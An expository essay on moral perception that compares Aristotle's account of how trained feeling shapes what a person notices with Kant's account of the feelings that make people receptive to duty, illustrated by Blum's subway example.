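# Moral perception and receptivity in Aristotle and Kant

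## The argument that noticing comes before deliberation

Philosophers use "moral perception" to mean noticing that something in a situation matters morally without first inferring it. It is a topic in moral psychology, the study of the mental capacities people use when they act well or badly. Much of the interest in it comes from the observation that a person can deliberate only about what she has noticed. If so, good action may depend on attention and feeling as well as good reasoning, and an ethical theory that deals only with reasoning is incomplete.

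The modern discussion borrows heavily from Aristotle (384–322 BC) and Immanuel Kant (1724–1804). Aristotle's main works on the subject are the *Nicomachean Ethics* and the *Eudemian Ethics*, which scholars cannot date much more precisely than the middle or later fourth century BC. Four of Kant's works bear on the question: the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) and *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). The usual summary is that Aristotle trusts feelings that a good upbringing has trained, while Kant trusts reason.

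### Two passengers on a train

In *Moral perception and particularity* (1994), the American philosopher Lawrence Blum gives an example that Vance and Werner quote at length in *Attentional Moral Perception* (2022). John and Joan are sitting on a subway train. The seats are all taken and some people are standing, though the car is not so full that everyone is uncomfortable. One of those standing is a woman in her thirties with two fairly full shopping bags. John is aware of her but pays her little attention, while Joan is distinctly aware that the woman is uncomfortable.

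John's eyesight is fine, and he could probably say afterwards that there was a woman with bags, but he has no sense that her discomfort is something to take into account. In Blum's example, he and Joan already differ in this way before either has done anything. Vance and Werner add that Joan knows to offer her seat because of what she has noticed.

Failing to notice is only one way to go wrong. Suppose that Ruth, across the aisle, also sees that the woman is struggling, but concludes that nobody owes her a seat because she chose to carry so much. Paul sees it too and concludes that he ought to get up, but stays where he is because he is tired. John has failed to notice, Ruth has arguably misjudged what the woman's discomfort requires, and Paul has failed to act on a sound judgement. The woman goes on standing in every case, so an observer could not tell the failures apart from behaviour alone.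 They also call for different remedies. Ruth can find her mistake by going back over her reasoning, but John cannot, because he never considered the question.

*Mistakes We Make*, a work on the same topic, similarly distinguishes the moments of recognition, deliberation and decision, and calls a breakdown in recognition "perceptual failure". Blum himself contrasts perception with moral judgement, by which he means the process that bridges the gap between a moral rule and a particular situation. Joan may accept a rule that one should relieve other people's discomfort when doing so is little trouble. She still has to decide whether the rule requires her to offer this woman her seat, or whether offering to take one of the bags would be enough. This judgement can go wrong even when she has perceived the situation accurately. Conversely, Blum argues that even if an agent tests her principles with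 strict impartiality and deliberates skilfully, all of it "may be for naught" if she does not see the situation accurately.

Philosophers disagree about how sharply noticing can be separated from judging. Vaccarino Bremner (2022), in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, quotes the Kantian philosopher Onora O'Neill, who separates them sharply. For O'Neill, someone who has noticed bullying must still decide whether to intervene, and noticing is at most an early warning that precedes practical judgement. Vaccarino Bremner replies that a person who sees an exchange as bullying, when she could have seen it as teasing, already has a good part of her answer. Both can be right about different cases, since Joan still has a lot to decide after noticing that someone is uncomfortable, while a bystander who sees that someone is being bullied has rather less to decide.

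### The terms

Deliberation is reasoning about what to do by comparing options in light of the considerations for and against them. An option is an action the agent takes to be open to her, such as giving up the seat or staying put. Aristotle says in Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people deliberate only about what their own efforts can bring about, so no Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians. A consideration is anything the agent counts for or against an option.

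A morally relevant feature is a fact about a situation that bears on what ought to be done in it, whether or not anyone takes it into account. The woman's discomfort is a morally relevant feature of the subway car for both John and Joan, but it is a consideration only for Joan. Vance and Werner call such features "moral difference-makers" and point out that almost any perceptible fact can be one in the right context. For example, it matters morally that a traffic light was red when a car has just hit a pedestrian, though redness hardly ever matters otherwise.

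A feature of a situation is salient when it stands out to an agent, so that it draws attention and is available for deliberation. A morally relevant feature may not be salient, and a salient one, such as a flashing advertisement, may have no moral relevance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) illustrates selective attention with a young man who asked Jean-Paul Sartre for advice in occupied Paris. He was torn between staying with his mother, who would otherwise be alone, and leaving to join the Free French forces in England. Those two claims stood out to him, while the prospect of eating French cheese or wearing a uniform did not.

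Philosophers dispute whether moral perception is literally perception. Werner (2023), in *How Naive Is Contentful Moral Perception?*, describes the strong view, on which people can perceive moral properties in the same sense as "tables, tigers, and tomatoes". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* sets out the main objections. Perceiving something seems to require that it causally affect the perceiver, and many philosophers doubt that wrongness causes anything. Wrongness also lacks a characteristic look of the kind a cat has. Defenders have replies to both objections, for instance that colours raise a similar causal puzzle and yet people see them. Vance and Werner propose a weaker view, attentional moral perception, on which perceptual attention tends to go to morally relevant features, and changing where attention goes can change what people judge and decide. The argument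 from noticing needs only this weaker view, because it requires that Joan see the strained arms and shifting feet and that they stand out to her, but not that she see a property such as "calling for help".

The word "receptivity" also causes trouble, above all in writing about Kant, because it has two senses. It can mean being open to the features of a situation, as Joan is open to the woman's discomfort. It can also mean being able to be moved by duty, which is how Kant uses it in *The Metaphysics of Morals* when he writes of the mind's receptivity to concepts of duty. Either capacity can exist without the other. A conscientious man absorbed in his newspaper doesn't notice the woman's situation, though duty would move him at once if he did. A pickpocket on the same train may notice her discomfort, as a sign that her hands are full, and not be moved by duty at all.

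Confusing receptivity with openness to a situation leads to opposite mistakes about Kant. Because he makes certain feelings a condition of being bound by duty, readers may infer that, for him, feeling reveals which facts matter. Or they may infer that he gives feeling no place in moral life, because he holds that it does not tell us what our duty is. Neither conclusion follows. It is clearest to reserve "receptivity" for the capacity to be moved in feeling by concepts of duty, and to call the other "openness to a situation".

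### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the case for the dependence of good action on feeling and attention runs as follows.

1. Deliberation works only on the options and considerations that are before the agent.
2. Attention selects what is before the agent, and this selection cannot always be the result of earlier deliberation, or deliberation would never begin.
3. The agent's feelings and concerns shape her attention.
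4. So right action depends on feeling and attention.
5. So reasoning alone cannot secure right action.

The opening premise, that deliberation needs material, applies to Kant's ethics as much as to anyone's. Kant asks agents to test their maxims, the principles on which they act, by considering whether they could will them as laws for everyone. A maxim states what the agent does, in what circumstances and for what end. As Vaccarino Bremner explains, drawing on the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, an agent can only apply this test to a maxim she has already formulated, and the test does not determine which facts belong in the maxim. If John has a maxim at all, it is something like "when I find a free seat on the way home, I will sit down and rest". He could will that as a law for everyone, even though it leaves out the woman.

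Few moral theories could do without some recognition of this sort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a possible exception, a form of utilitarianism in which every choice sets the same task of producing the most good, so there is never a special moral issue to notice. In more plausible versions, such as John Stuart Mill's, people mostly follow familiar rules of thumb but must recognise the unusual situations in which those rules mislead. One might add that even someone who calculates the best outcome every time has to notice whom her action will affect before she can include them in the calculation.

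The second premise rests on a regress. If an agent had to deliberate about what to attend to before she could deliberate about what to do, she would first have to deliberate about what to attend to in that earlier deliberation, and so on. Aristotle makes a related point in Book 3 when he says that people do not deliberate about particular facts, such as whether this is bread or whether it has been baked as it should. These are matters of perception, and people who were always deliberating would "go on without limit". He also says that people deliberate about how to reach an end and take the end as given. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. So on Aristotle's account, neither the goal nor the facts come from deliberation.

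In the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle asks what starts deliberation. It cannot be a prior deliberation, since that would lead to a regress, and he answers that it is "god". *Aristotle on the Starting-Point of Motion in the Soul* (2012) takes this to mean the prime mover, the ultimate source of motion in his system, and rejects a popular reading that it is something divine within the soul. Neither reading makes attention the starting-point. The regress shows that something other than deliberation must come first, but identifying it requires a further claim about human psychology. In *Moral Perception and Responsiveness*, DesAutels (2012) makes such a claim, arguing that mental processes run in real time and that people cannot always consciously direct or control what they perceive. Experiments on how options come to mind are also relevant.

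The claim about feeling is a different sort of premise, because no regress argument supports it and an agent whose attention was guided by something other than feeling is at least conceivable. Its appeal comes from cases like Joan's. She presumably notices the woman because she generally cares whether people around her are comfortable. Someone who did not care could have the same view down the carriage and notice only two bags and a coat.

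### Where one can get off

The steps should be assessed one by one, though they are easy to accept together. A person can grant that deliberation needs material, and that something other than deliberation supplies it, while denying that feeling supplies it. Barbara Herman, another Kantian, holds that people learn "rules of moral salience" as they grow up, which teach them to pick out what calls for moral attention. On her view, Joan might notice the woman because somebody taught her as a child to look out for people struggling with loads, whatever she happens to feel. *Mistakes We Make* lists principles, concepts and a set of skills as the components of accurate moral perception, and does not list feeling separately. A defender of the argument will answer that such training works through feeling or lapses without it, but that is an empirical claim, which the regress does not support.

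One can accept that feelings shape attention and still think it a misfortune. The Stoics, the Greek and Roman school that came after Aristotle, agreed with him that a person's motivations affect how truly she sees the world. But while he thought emotions could aid clear sight, they thought emotions obstructed it. Fear makes a danger seem larger, for example, and fondness hides a friend's faults. "Shapes" in the third step covers both helping and distorting, but the conclusion that right action depends on feeling requires feelings that help. If the Stoics were right, good action would depend on feeling only in the sense that less feeling would be better.

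The argument can also fail when it moves from the claim that right action depends on feeling and attention to the claim that reasoning is insufficient. An agent may be unable to control her attention at a given moment but able to shape it over months. If John learns from a friend that he overlooks people on trains, he can decide to look up at every stop, and after a while he may do so without deciding. Vance and Werner allow for this when they mention feedback between moral judgements and perceptual processing over time, and DesAutels sketches ways of bringing perception into line with people's conscious commitments. One could therefore argue that right action depends on attention, but that attention depends in the long run on reasoning, so reasoning still governs action. The obvious objection is that John needed his friend to tell him what he was missing. The strength of this defence of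 reasoning depends on whether people can find their own blind spots by reasoning or need others to point them out.

Another way to resist the last step starts from Kant's idea that reason itself can produce a feeling, respect for the moral law. If reason produced every feeling on which right action depends, right action would still depend on feeling, but reasoning would need no help from outside. This explains being moved by duty better than it explains noticing a stranger's discomfort, which is one reason to distinguish the two senses of receptivity.

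Part of the disagreement is about words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends a broad definition of moral reasoning, on which the processes that make people aware of moral issues are integral to it. That definition makes it trivially false that reasoning leaves out attention. The argument's last step is a substantial claim only if "reasoning" means deliberation in the narrow sense of comparing options already in view. The word "secure" also needs care, because very little guarantees right action, and even good feeling does not. The interesting question is whether deliberation could make right action reliable without well-directed attention and feeling.

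### Why the usual contrast needs checking

On the textbook picture, Aristotle accepts all five steps of the argument, and Kant must stop it somewhere before the end. The evidence about Aristotle is mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* calls him the "forefather" of particularism, the view that the moral truth about a case does not derive from general principles, and cites his remark that in ethics "judgment depends on perception". But Aristotle plainly did not think that trained feeling could replace working things out. He compares deliberation to the analysis of a geometrical construction, in which one works back from the goal to a step one can take now, and he defines choice as *deliberate* desire.

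The contrast also obscures a difference over the form of moral reasoning, which has little to do with feeling. The entry on moral reasoning suggests one reading of Aristotle in which all practical reasoning has the same form, and the virtuous person's reasoning differs from the vicious person's only in being directed towards things that are truly good. Kant, by contrast, gives moral reasoning its own form, the universalising of maxims, which separates it from the prudent pursuit of happiness. Two philosophers could disagree about this and still agree on what has to happen before deliberation starts.

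Despite Kant's supposed distrust of feeling, *The Metaphysics of Morals* names several feelings, including moral feeling and love of one's neighbour, that a person must be capable of before she can be put under any duty. Kant adds that there can therefore be no duty to acquire them.

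## Aristotle on how character shapes what a person sees

Aristotle thought that people have to train their feelings, partly because feelings affect what a person sees. He makes the case across several books of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Scholars cite the work by page and column of Immanuel Bekker's nineteenth-century edition of the Greek, so 1106b is the second column of page 1106.

### Feeling the right amount

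In Book II (1106b), Aristotle says that virtue of character aims at a mean in feelings and actions. People can feel fear, confidence, anger, pity and pleasure too much or too little. They hit the mean when they have these feelings at the right times, about the right objects, towards the right people and in the right way.

For Aristotle, the mean is the response that fits the person and the situation, which is not always a moderate one. Moderate anger would be too little at a massacre and too much at a spilled drink. Arithmetic can't find the mean either. Aristotle points out that if ten pounds of food is too much for someone and two pounds too little, it doesn't follow that a trainer should prescribe six, which might be too little for the wrestler Milo and too much for a beginner.

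Aristotle admits that the formula of aiming at the intermediate gives little guidance. Someone who knew only this, he says at 1138b, would be like a patient who knew only to take whatever medicines the medical art prescribes. A person also needs perception, as Aristotle explains when he discusses anger in Book IV (1126a–b). It is not easy to define how, with whom, at what and for how long one should be angry, or how far someone can stray before he deserves blame. "The decision," he writes, "depends on the particular facts and on perception." He says much the same near the end of Book II (1109b).

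In both places Aristotle is asking about degree. Suppose a father shouts at his daughter for running into the road. He is right to be angry, but at some point he has shouted for too long. No rule sets the number of seconds, though someone watching the girl's face could probably tell. These remarks show that, for Aristotle, perception settles some moral questions. They do not yet show that perception is also what first raises them, as the argument from noticing requires.

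### Perception in Book VI

Book VI discusses the intellectual virtues, including practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the virtue of judging well what to do. At 1141b, Aristotle says that practical wisdom must recognise particulars as well as universals, because action is concerned with particulars. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, is less able to produce health than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. At 1142a he adds that a young person can be a fine geometer but not practically wise, because particulars become familiar through experience, which takes time. Deliberation can go wrong about the universal or the particular, since a person may not know that heavy water is bad, or may not know that this water is heavy.

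Aristotle says that practical wisdom is concerned with the "ultimate particular", which we grasp by perception rather than by scientific knowledge. This perception is like seeing that the figure in front of us is a triangle, rather than perceiving a quality that belongs to a single sense, as colour belongs to sight.

Scholars disagree about what Aristotle means by the triangle. *Ethical perception*, a recent article by Conderana Cerrillo on these chapters, describes two readings. In John Burnet's, a geometer solving a problem breaks a complicated figure down into simpler ones until he reaches a triangle and sees that he can go no further. Deliberation likewise stops when the agent sees something she can do now. In the other reading, the geometer sees a particular thing, such as a spearhead, as a triangle, and the practically wise person similarly sees her situation in light of her goal. Conderana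 prefers this second reading because Burnet's works only for figures with straight sides, while Aristotle is talking about mathematics in general.

If Burnet is right, the triangle passage describes how deliberation stops and has little to do with what a person notices before she starts deliberating. Aristotle's next remark, that "there will be a limit" in this direction too, seems to support Burnet's reading, as does his comparison of deliberation with geometrical analysis in Book III. The passage is therefore weaker evidence for moral perception than its fame suggests.

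A passage at 1143a–b is better evidence. Here Aristotle discusses *nous*, the grasp of something without argument, which W. D. Ross translates as "intuitive reason". In proofs it grasps the first principles, and in practical reasoning it grasps "the last and variable fact", the particular circumstance to which the reasoning applies. Aristotle says that people must have perception of such facts, and that this perception is intuitive reason. This seems to conflict with 1142a, where he contrasts practical wisdom with intuitive reason, but he may be using the term more narrowly there, for the grasp of first principles alone.

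Aristotle also says that people start from particular facts in coming to grasp the end, because they reach universals from particulars. So noticing particulars helps a person form principles as well as see when to apply them. Joan, the observant passenger on the subway, presumably learned what consideration is from many small cases like the woman with the bags. If she had missed them all, she would have had less to form the principle from. For the same reason, Aristotle advises people to listen to the unproved opinions of those who are older or practically wise, whose experience "has given them an eye".

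Aristotle returns to the image of the eye at 1144a, where he argues that this eye cannot develop properly without virtue. He distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness, which is the ability to achieve whatever goal a person sets. Virtue makes a person aim at the right goal, and practical wisdom makes her take the right means to it. Practical reasoning starts from a view of what is best, and only a good person sees what is best, because vice distorts that view.

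At 1140b, Aristotle says that pleasure and pain destroy judgements about what to do, but not every kind of judgement. They do not destroy, for example, the judgement that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles. An embezzler may therefore be an excellent accountant who adds up the columns correctly but no longer sees any reason not to steal.

### How upbringing changes what looks good

In Book III (1113a), Aristotle explains how a person can be wrong about the good. The good is the true object of wish, he argues, but each person wishes for what appears good to her. If people wished only for what is good, then someone who chose badly would not have wished for the thing he chose. If the object of wish were simply what seems good, nothing would be worth wishing for by nature, and opposite things could be worth wishing for for different people. What appears good to a good person is what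 is truly good. Aristotle compares her to a healthy person, for whom truly wholesome things are wholesome, while a sick person may find them bitter. The good person sees the truth in each kind of case, "being as it were the norm and measure" of it. Most people go wrong because of pleasure, which appears good when it is not.

This last remark explains why moral education has to work on pleasure. Aristotle says in Book II (1103a) that people acquire the virtues of character by habit, not by nature. Nobody could train a stone to move upwards by repeatedly throwing it into the air, but people do change with practice. According to the third chapter of the book (1104b), practice mostly changes what they enjoy. Someone who abstains from bodily pleasures is temperate if they are glad to do so, but not if they resent it. Aristotle agrees with Plato that a good education teaches people from childhood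 to enjoy and be pained by the right things.

A girl whose parents make her share her toys may mind at first. If things go well, she finds that playing with another child is more fun than guarding a toy, and after some years she likes giving things to people. Because pleasure makes things look good, a change in what she enjoys also changes what looks good to her. She doesn't need an argument for generosity, though one may later help her understand what she has learned.

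Explaining what looks good to a person does not yet explain what she notices. Conderana gives an example in which two people see someone trip in the street. One sees a chance to help and the other sees something funny. The fallen person's old age saddens one of them, while the other does not notice it. The first contrast is close to what Aristotle says about appearances, because both onlookers have noticed the fall and it strikes them differently. The second is a difference in what they notice. To get from the first to the second, we have to add that people tend to notice what bears on the things they care about. This psychological claim is plausible, and Aristotle probably believed it, but his remarks about goals do not establish it.

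Aristotle considers the objection that it is unfair to blame people for what they fail to see (1114a–b). The objector says that everyone aims at what appears good, but nobody controls the appearance, because "the end appears to each man in a form answering to his character". Aristotle replies that if people are somehow responsible for their characters, they are also somehow responsible for how things appear to them. This reply works better for adults who have let their characters worsen than for someone whose upbringing was bad from the start and who, in a phrase from Book X (1179b), has never tasted what is fine.

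### The subway passenger's reasoning

Aristotle sometimes explains an action by setting out the thoughts behind it as a short argument, which commentators call a practical syllogism. It has a universal premise, about what is good or what one should do, and a particular premise about the situation. Joan's might run as follows.

1. One should relieve another person's discomfort when doing so costs little.
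2. This woman is uncomfortable, and my seat would relieve her at little cost to me.
3. So I should give her my seat.

Joan need not recite the syllogism to herself. It shows what must be true of her for her standing up to make sense as a considerate act. She has the universal premise from her upbringing, and she gets the particular one by noticing that someone is in discomfort. John may accept the universal premise just as sincerely, but he has nothing to apply it to. He probably won't even think of it, since seeing someone in discomfort would normally bring it to mind.

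For the second premise, Joan has to see the woman's arms and also recognise that nothing else in the situation stops the general principle from applying. She would reach the wrong conclusion if she overlooked a man on crutches standing behind the woman. Conderana makes this point with a similar syllogism, in which friends should help each other, a friend is short of money, and the conclusion is to lend him some. The agent still has to work out how much to give, and whether it should be a loan or a gift.

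### Weakness of will

Aristotle uses the same structure when he tries to explain weakness of will (*akrasia*), in which a person acts against what she knows to be best. Socrates had denied that this ever happens. In the third chapter of Book VII (1147a), Aristotle distinguishes between having knowledge and using it. A sleeping geometer still knows geometry. Similarly, someone can have both premises of a practical syllogism and act against them, if he is "using only the universal premiss and not the particular". Aristotle's example is a man who knows that dry food is good for everyone, that he is a man, and that food of a certain kind is dry, but who either doesn't know that the food in front of him is of that kind or isn't using that knowledge.

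Passion keeps a person from using the last premise in his reasoning, which Aristotle describes at 1147b as an opinion about a perceptible object that determines what people do. Someone in the grip of passion either lacks this premise or has it only in the way that a drunk mumbling the verses of Empedocles knows them. Desire may also lead him to act on a different premise. In Aristotle's example, a man believes he should not taste something, but he also thinks that sweet things are pleasant and that this is sweet, and his appetite moves him to taste it.

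Paul, the tired passenger, thinks he ought to get up but doesn't. On Aristotle's account, he has the particular premise, but his tiredness has stopped him from using it. He is thinking about how comfortable the seat is. He could still say "that poor woman", but the words have no more effect on him than the verses have on the drunk who recites them.

This explanation fits Paul imperfectly. He has already concluded that he should get up, and he must have used the premise to reach that conclusion. Later in Book VII (1150b), Aristotle says that some weak-willed people, like him, deliberate and then fail to stand by the result. One could say that Paul used the premise for a moment and stopped using it when the time came to move. Otherwise we have to accept that the account explains only some cases of weakness.

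If it does explain Paul, his failure is more like John's than it first appeared. John never had the premise and Paul is not using it, so both would benefit from seeing the woman's situation more vividly. Eve Rabinoff (2018) takes this view in *Perception in Aristotle's Ethics*, arguing that weak-willed people act on a faulty way of perceiving things, which can contradict what they think without their being aware of it. She compares this to implicit bias, in which people's behavior conflicts with their stated beliefs. On this view, telling Paul to try harder would do little good, because he needs to change how things look to him when he is tired.

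### Whether this is really perception

Rabinoff's book defends the view that, for Aristotle, perception itself takes in the ethical significance of things. She starts from a difficulty. Aristotle repeatedly says that we grasp particulars through perception, so perception should be how we grasp that a particular person needs help. But he also explains perception as a power of bodily organs on which objects act, and it would be odd if goodness acted on an eye. The easy solution is that perception supplies only data, such as shapes and sounds, and intellect judges what they mean for action. Rabinoff says this makes perception "merely instrumental" and gives two arguments against it.

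Rabinoff's first argument is that if intellect supplied everything ethical, a person would recognise the right act by bringing the case under a general category. There could then be rules for doing this, and Aristotle denies that there are. Her second is that colours and shapes alone are too little for intellect to work with. A defender of the instrumental view can answer the second argument by pointing out that, for Aristotle, we also perceive "the son of Diares", a person and not just a coloured shape. Rabinoff replies that intellect would still need a rule to decide whether he is a suitable object of generosity, such as a rule against being generous to the rich.

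Everything then depends on the first argument, which has a gap. Intellect might judge each case on its merits without following any rule that could be written down. A good editor can tell that a paragraph is too long without having a rule about length, but we don't conclude that she judges this by sight. Rabinoff also appeals to stage fright. A speaker who knows the Gettysburg Address by heart may be unable to say a word of it in front of an audience, which shows that being in a situation affects a person in a way that no preparation captures. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the speaker perceives anything ethical.

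Rabinoff's positive proposal is more persuasive. She compares ethical perception to reading one's native language. A reader had to use her intellect to learn the language, but now she simply sees what the words mean. Human perception in general may be like this, so that what a person has come to understand affects what she perceives. This also answers the worry that virtue would no longer be a rational excellence if perception governed it, because on Rabinoff's account a virtuous person's perception is already rational.

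Conderana reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He divides good action into searching for what to do, judging what the search turns up, and carrying it out. The second stage relies on three virtues that Aristotle discusses in chapters 10 and 11 of Book VI. A person uses judgement (*gnome*) to consider whether what law or custom prescribes fits the present case, understanding (*synesis*) to assess another person's advice, such as a friend's suggestion to change jobs, and intuitive reason to take in what the circumstances themselves call for. As Conderana reads Aristotle, all three give deliberation its starting-points, as the argument from noticing requires.

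Conderana defends this reading against R. Martin, who argued in 1977 that Aristotle has a theory of ordinary perception with ethical relevance, but no theory of ethical perception. On Martin's view, if I explain why I am taking a man's call by saying "he is my father", I state a plain fact that matters ethically because of something else I believe. Conderana replies that some things appear as morally relevant from the start. He points out that Aristotle uses the same Greek phrase (*hōs dei*) when he says we perceive whether bread has been baked "as it should" and when he describes the circumstances that make an action virtuous. But the phrase is an ordinary one, and a baker can tell that a loaf is underdone without any moral insight. Conderana's comparison of ethical perception to reading an X-ray is stronger, since a doctor can pick out a fracture that a patient looking at the same image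 misses. The comparison supports the claim that training helps people notice relevant features, but Martin could accept that claim.

The most direct case against ethical perception is in Dhananjay Jagannathan's dissertation, *The Labors of Wisdom* (2017), which finds no good evidence in Aristotle's ethics or psychology that we perceive moral properties. Aristotle recognises objects peculiar to one sense, objects common to several, such as shape, and incidental objects, such as the son of Diares. The view that we perceive moral properties is hard even to state in these terms. When Aristotle discusses perception in deliberation, his example is bread. Jagannathan adds that readers have inferred from Aristotle's remarks about eyes that virtue involves literal perception, though nobody has inferred from his phrase about tasting what is fine that virtue involves the tongue.

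Jagannathan also explains what experience gives people in a different way. He takes experience in ethics to be a stock of rough generalisations, each with exceptions, about what to do in what kinds of case. He compares it to the experience of the politicians Aristotle discusses at the end of Book X (1181a–b), who know what sorts of laws suit what sorts of cities, unlike people who can only tell afterwards whether a law has worked. On this view, Joan's "eye" would consist partly in knowing that people with heavy shopping are usually glad of a seat, though he grants that she still has to see whether this is such a case.

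The two sides are closer on this last point than they sound, since both accept that a person must pick out the relevant particulars without deliberating about them, and that experience makes her better at it. They disagree about whether she also perceives the significance of those particulars or grasps it by thinking. The evidence from Aristotle's psychology favours Jagannathan, because Rabinoff has to build her account of intellectual perception from only hints in Aristotle. However, John has the same trouble on either view.

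### What sets the goal

A second dispute concerns the claim at 1144a that virtue makes the goal right while practical wisdom finds the means. Read literally, this means that the trained, non-rational part of the soul chooses the goals. Many commentators resist this reading because it seems to give Aristotle David Hume's view that reason only serves ends set by desire. People would then pursue things because they wanted them and not because the things were good.

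Jessica Moss thinks readers can take Aristotle at his word without accepting this consequence. In *Virtue Makes the Goal Right* (2011) and later work, she argues that the non-rational part of the soul has its own kind of cognition. Things *appear* good to it, much as the sun appears to be a foot across even to people who know it is far larger. These appearances come from perception, above all from pleasure, and persist in memory and imagination. A person who has practised generous acts and enjoyed them comes to see generosity as good, which gives her the goal, and she then uses reason to work out how to achieve it. Rabinoff explains that, on Moss's account, this non-rational goal is not a mere desire, since the virtuous person wants to be generous because it appears good to her.

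Moss's reading explains habituation well, and it has strong support in Book VII. At 1151a, in a passage Conderana quotes, Aristotle says that virtue, whether natural or acquired by habit, teaches the starting-points of action. Reason does not teach them, just as it does not teach the hypotheses of mathematics.

Intellectualists, who hold that reason helps set the goal, rely on other passages. At 1142b, Aristotle says that good deliberation is correct about what conduces to the end "of which practical wisdom is the true apprehension". If "which" refers to the end, practical wisdom grasps the goal as well as the means. But the Greek also allows "which" to refer to what conduces to the end, so the sentence does little to settle the question. Intellectualists can also cite 1144b, where Aristotle compares natural good qualities without reason to a strong body without sight, which falls harder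 because it is strong. He adds that virtue in the strict sense involves practical wisdom, so when virtue sets the goal, reason may already have helped to shape it. The mention of *natural* virtue at 1151a makes this reply harder to sustain, because natural virtue lacks practical wisdom.

*Phronesis and Contemplation* (2021) raises a more specific problem for Moss. Aristotle argues in Book X that the happiest life, strictly speaking, is one of contemplation. People usually come to this view by philosophical reflection, so it is hard to see how a practically wise person could know it if her goals came only from the habits of her non-rational soul. Rabinoff has a more general worry, that Aristotle ranks intellect above the rest of the soul and would find it strange for the lower part to set the higher part's aims. She proposes instead that intellect sets the goal through perceptions it has already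 informed.

Moss's account seems right about where most people's goals come from. Children care about fairness long before they can say what is good about it. The intellectualists are probably right that an adult can revise her goals by thinking about them, as Aristotle must have hoped when he lectured on ethics. But he says at 1095b that his audience needs a good upbringing to benefit from the lectures, so even an adult's reflection depends on how things already appear to her.

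### The charge of circularity

Aristotle makes the good person the measure of what is good, so he needs to explain who the good person is. His explanation appears circular, because the right thing to do is what a virtuous person sees to be right, and a virtuous person is someone who sees the right thing to do. His definition of virtue (1106b–1107a) adds to the problem. It defines the mean by the principle that a practically wise person would use, and he later says that nobody can be practically wise without being good. If Joan and John disagreed about whether the woman needed a seat, each could claim to be the one who saw clearly.

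At 1113a, Aristotle says that the truth appears to the good person, so there must already be a truth for her to see. He does not say that her opinions make things good, and he calls her the measure only "as it were". The comparison with health works the same way. We trust a healthy person's palate over a feverish one's, but a doctor can identify health without asking who finds honey sweet, for example by taking the patient's temperature.

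Aristotle therefore needs something that does for virtue what the thermometer does for health. His best candidate is an account of what the virtues are for. Jagannathan notes that when Aristotle returns to the subject in Book X (1176a), the standard is the good person's virtue, not her faculty of perception. On Jagannathan's reading, the practically wise also understand what is worthwhile about each virtue. Courage, for example, matters because it preserves a political community, and generosity because it helps sustain friendships. If someone claims to see that a gift would be generous, other people can ask whether it would do what generosity is supposed to do. Joan could point out that the woman keeps shifting her bags from hand to hand, and that a stranger's small kindness makes a crowded train easier for everyone. John could understand these reasons even if he doesn't yet notice what Joan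 notices.

This turns a small circle into a larger one. To agree that friendship and a stable community are worth having, people need some shared idea of a good human life, and Aristotle thinks a bad upbringing can damage that too. The larger circle is still an improvement because it has more places where a mistake could come to light, including the needs all people share whatever their upbringing. But it doesn't guarantee that a whole society will discover its blind spot. Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature, even though he knew that some of his contemporaries thought slavery contrary to nature and wrote a reply to them.

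## Kant on the feelings that make us receptive to duty and to need

Aristotle's good person relies on feelings that other people trained, so she is lucky if they trained her well. Kant does not want moral worth to depend on this kind of luck. In the first part of the *Groundwork*, he describes a friend of humanity, a man who enjoys making other people happy (4:398, by volume and page of the Prussian Academy edition). Kant thinks the man's kindness deserves praise. Kant then imagines that grief extinguishes the man's sympathy, so that other people's troubles no longer move him, though he could still relieve them. If the man tears himself out of this numbness and helps because it is his duty, Kant says, his action has genuine moral worth for the first time.

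His earlier kindness only happened to agree with duty. The same warmth might have led him to write a glowing reference for an incompetent friend. Kant calls inclination "blind and servile, whether it is kindly or not" in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (5:118). Paytas (2015), in *Rational Beings with Emotional Needs*, warns against reading too much into such remarks. Kant is asking about moral worth, a special value that earns an action esteem, and an action done from sympathy can be permissible without it. A virtuous person need not try to do everything from duty. Paytas also cites Kant's book on religion (6:58), where Kant describes natural inclinations as good in themselves and the attempt to root them out as blameworthy.

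Kant assumes that the friend of humanity knows who needs help, but doesn't explain how he knows. Perhaps people ask him for help, or perhaps he still has habits of looking that he formed while he was sympathetic. Paytas imagines a similar man, cold by temperament, who sees his elderly neighbour carrying her laundry. He realises that he has passed up too many chances to help people lately, and he offers to carry it. His sense of duty leads him to help, but only once he has seen the laundry. A grieving man on the subway could overlook the woman with the bags just as John did, and nothing in Kant's example suggests that his sense of duty would prevent it.

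### Respect

The man who helps from duty does have one kind of feeling, which is respect for the moral law. Paul Guyer opens *Moral feelings in the Metaphysics of Morals* (2011) with the relevant passages of the *Groundwork*. Kant says there that when we act from duty, only the moral law and "pure respect for this practical law" determine the will (4:400–401). He grants in a footnote that respect is a feeling, but says it is "self-wrought by means of a rational concept" and so differs in kind from inclination and fear. For example, a driver who slows down out of respect for the law in Kant's sense has a feeling that comes from recognising that she must, whereas fear of a fine is a feeling about what may happen to her.

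Scholars disagree about whether this feeling moves people to act or only accompanies the recognition of duty that moves them. Kolomý, in *Kant on Moral Feeling and Respect*, argues that the feeling moves them. He cites Kant's statement at 4:460 that, for beings with senses, reason needs the power to produce a feeling of pleasure in doing one's duty. On the opposing, "intellectualist" view, the recognition of duty moves the will directly and the feeling is a by-product. On both views, respect arises when an agent recognises a duty, which is too late to make her aware that somebody needs help.

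### The four predispositions

Kant gave feeling a larger role in the Doctrine of Virtue (1797), the second half of *The Metaphysics of Morals*. Section XII of its introduction (6:399–403) lists four "predispositions": moral feeling, conscience, love of one's neighbour and respect for oneself. In Thomas Kingsmill Abbott's translation of the introduction, *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, Kant describes them as natural capacities "to be affected by notions of duty". He says that everyone has them and that duty can bind people only because they do.

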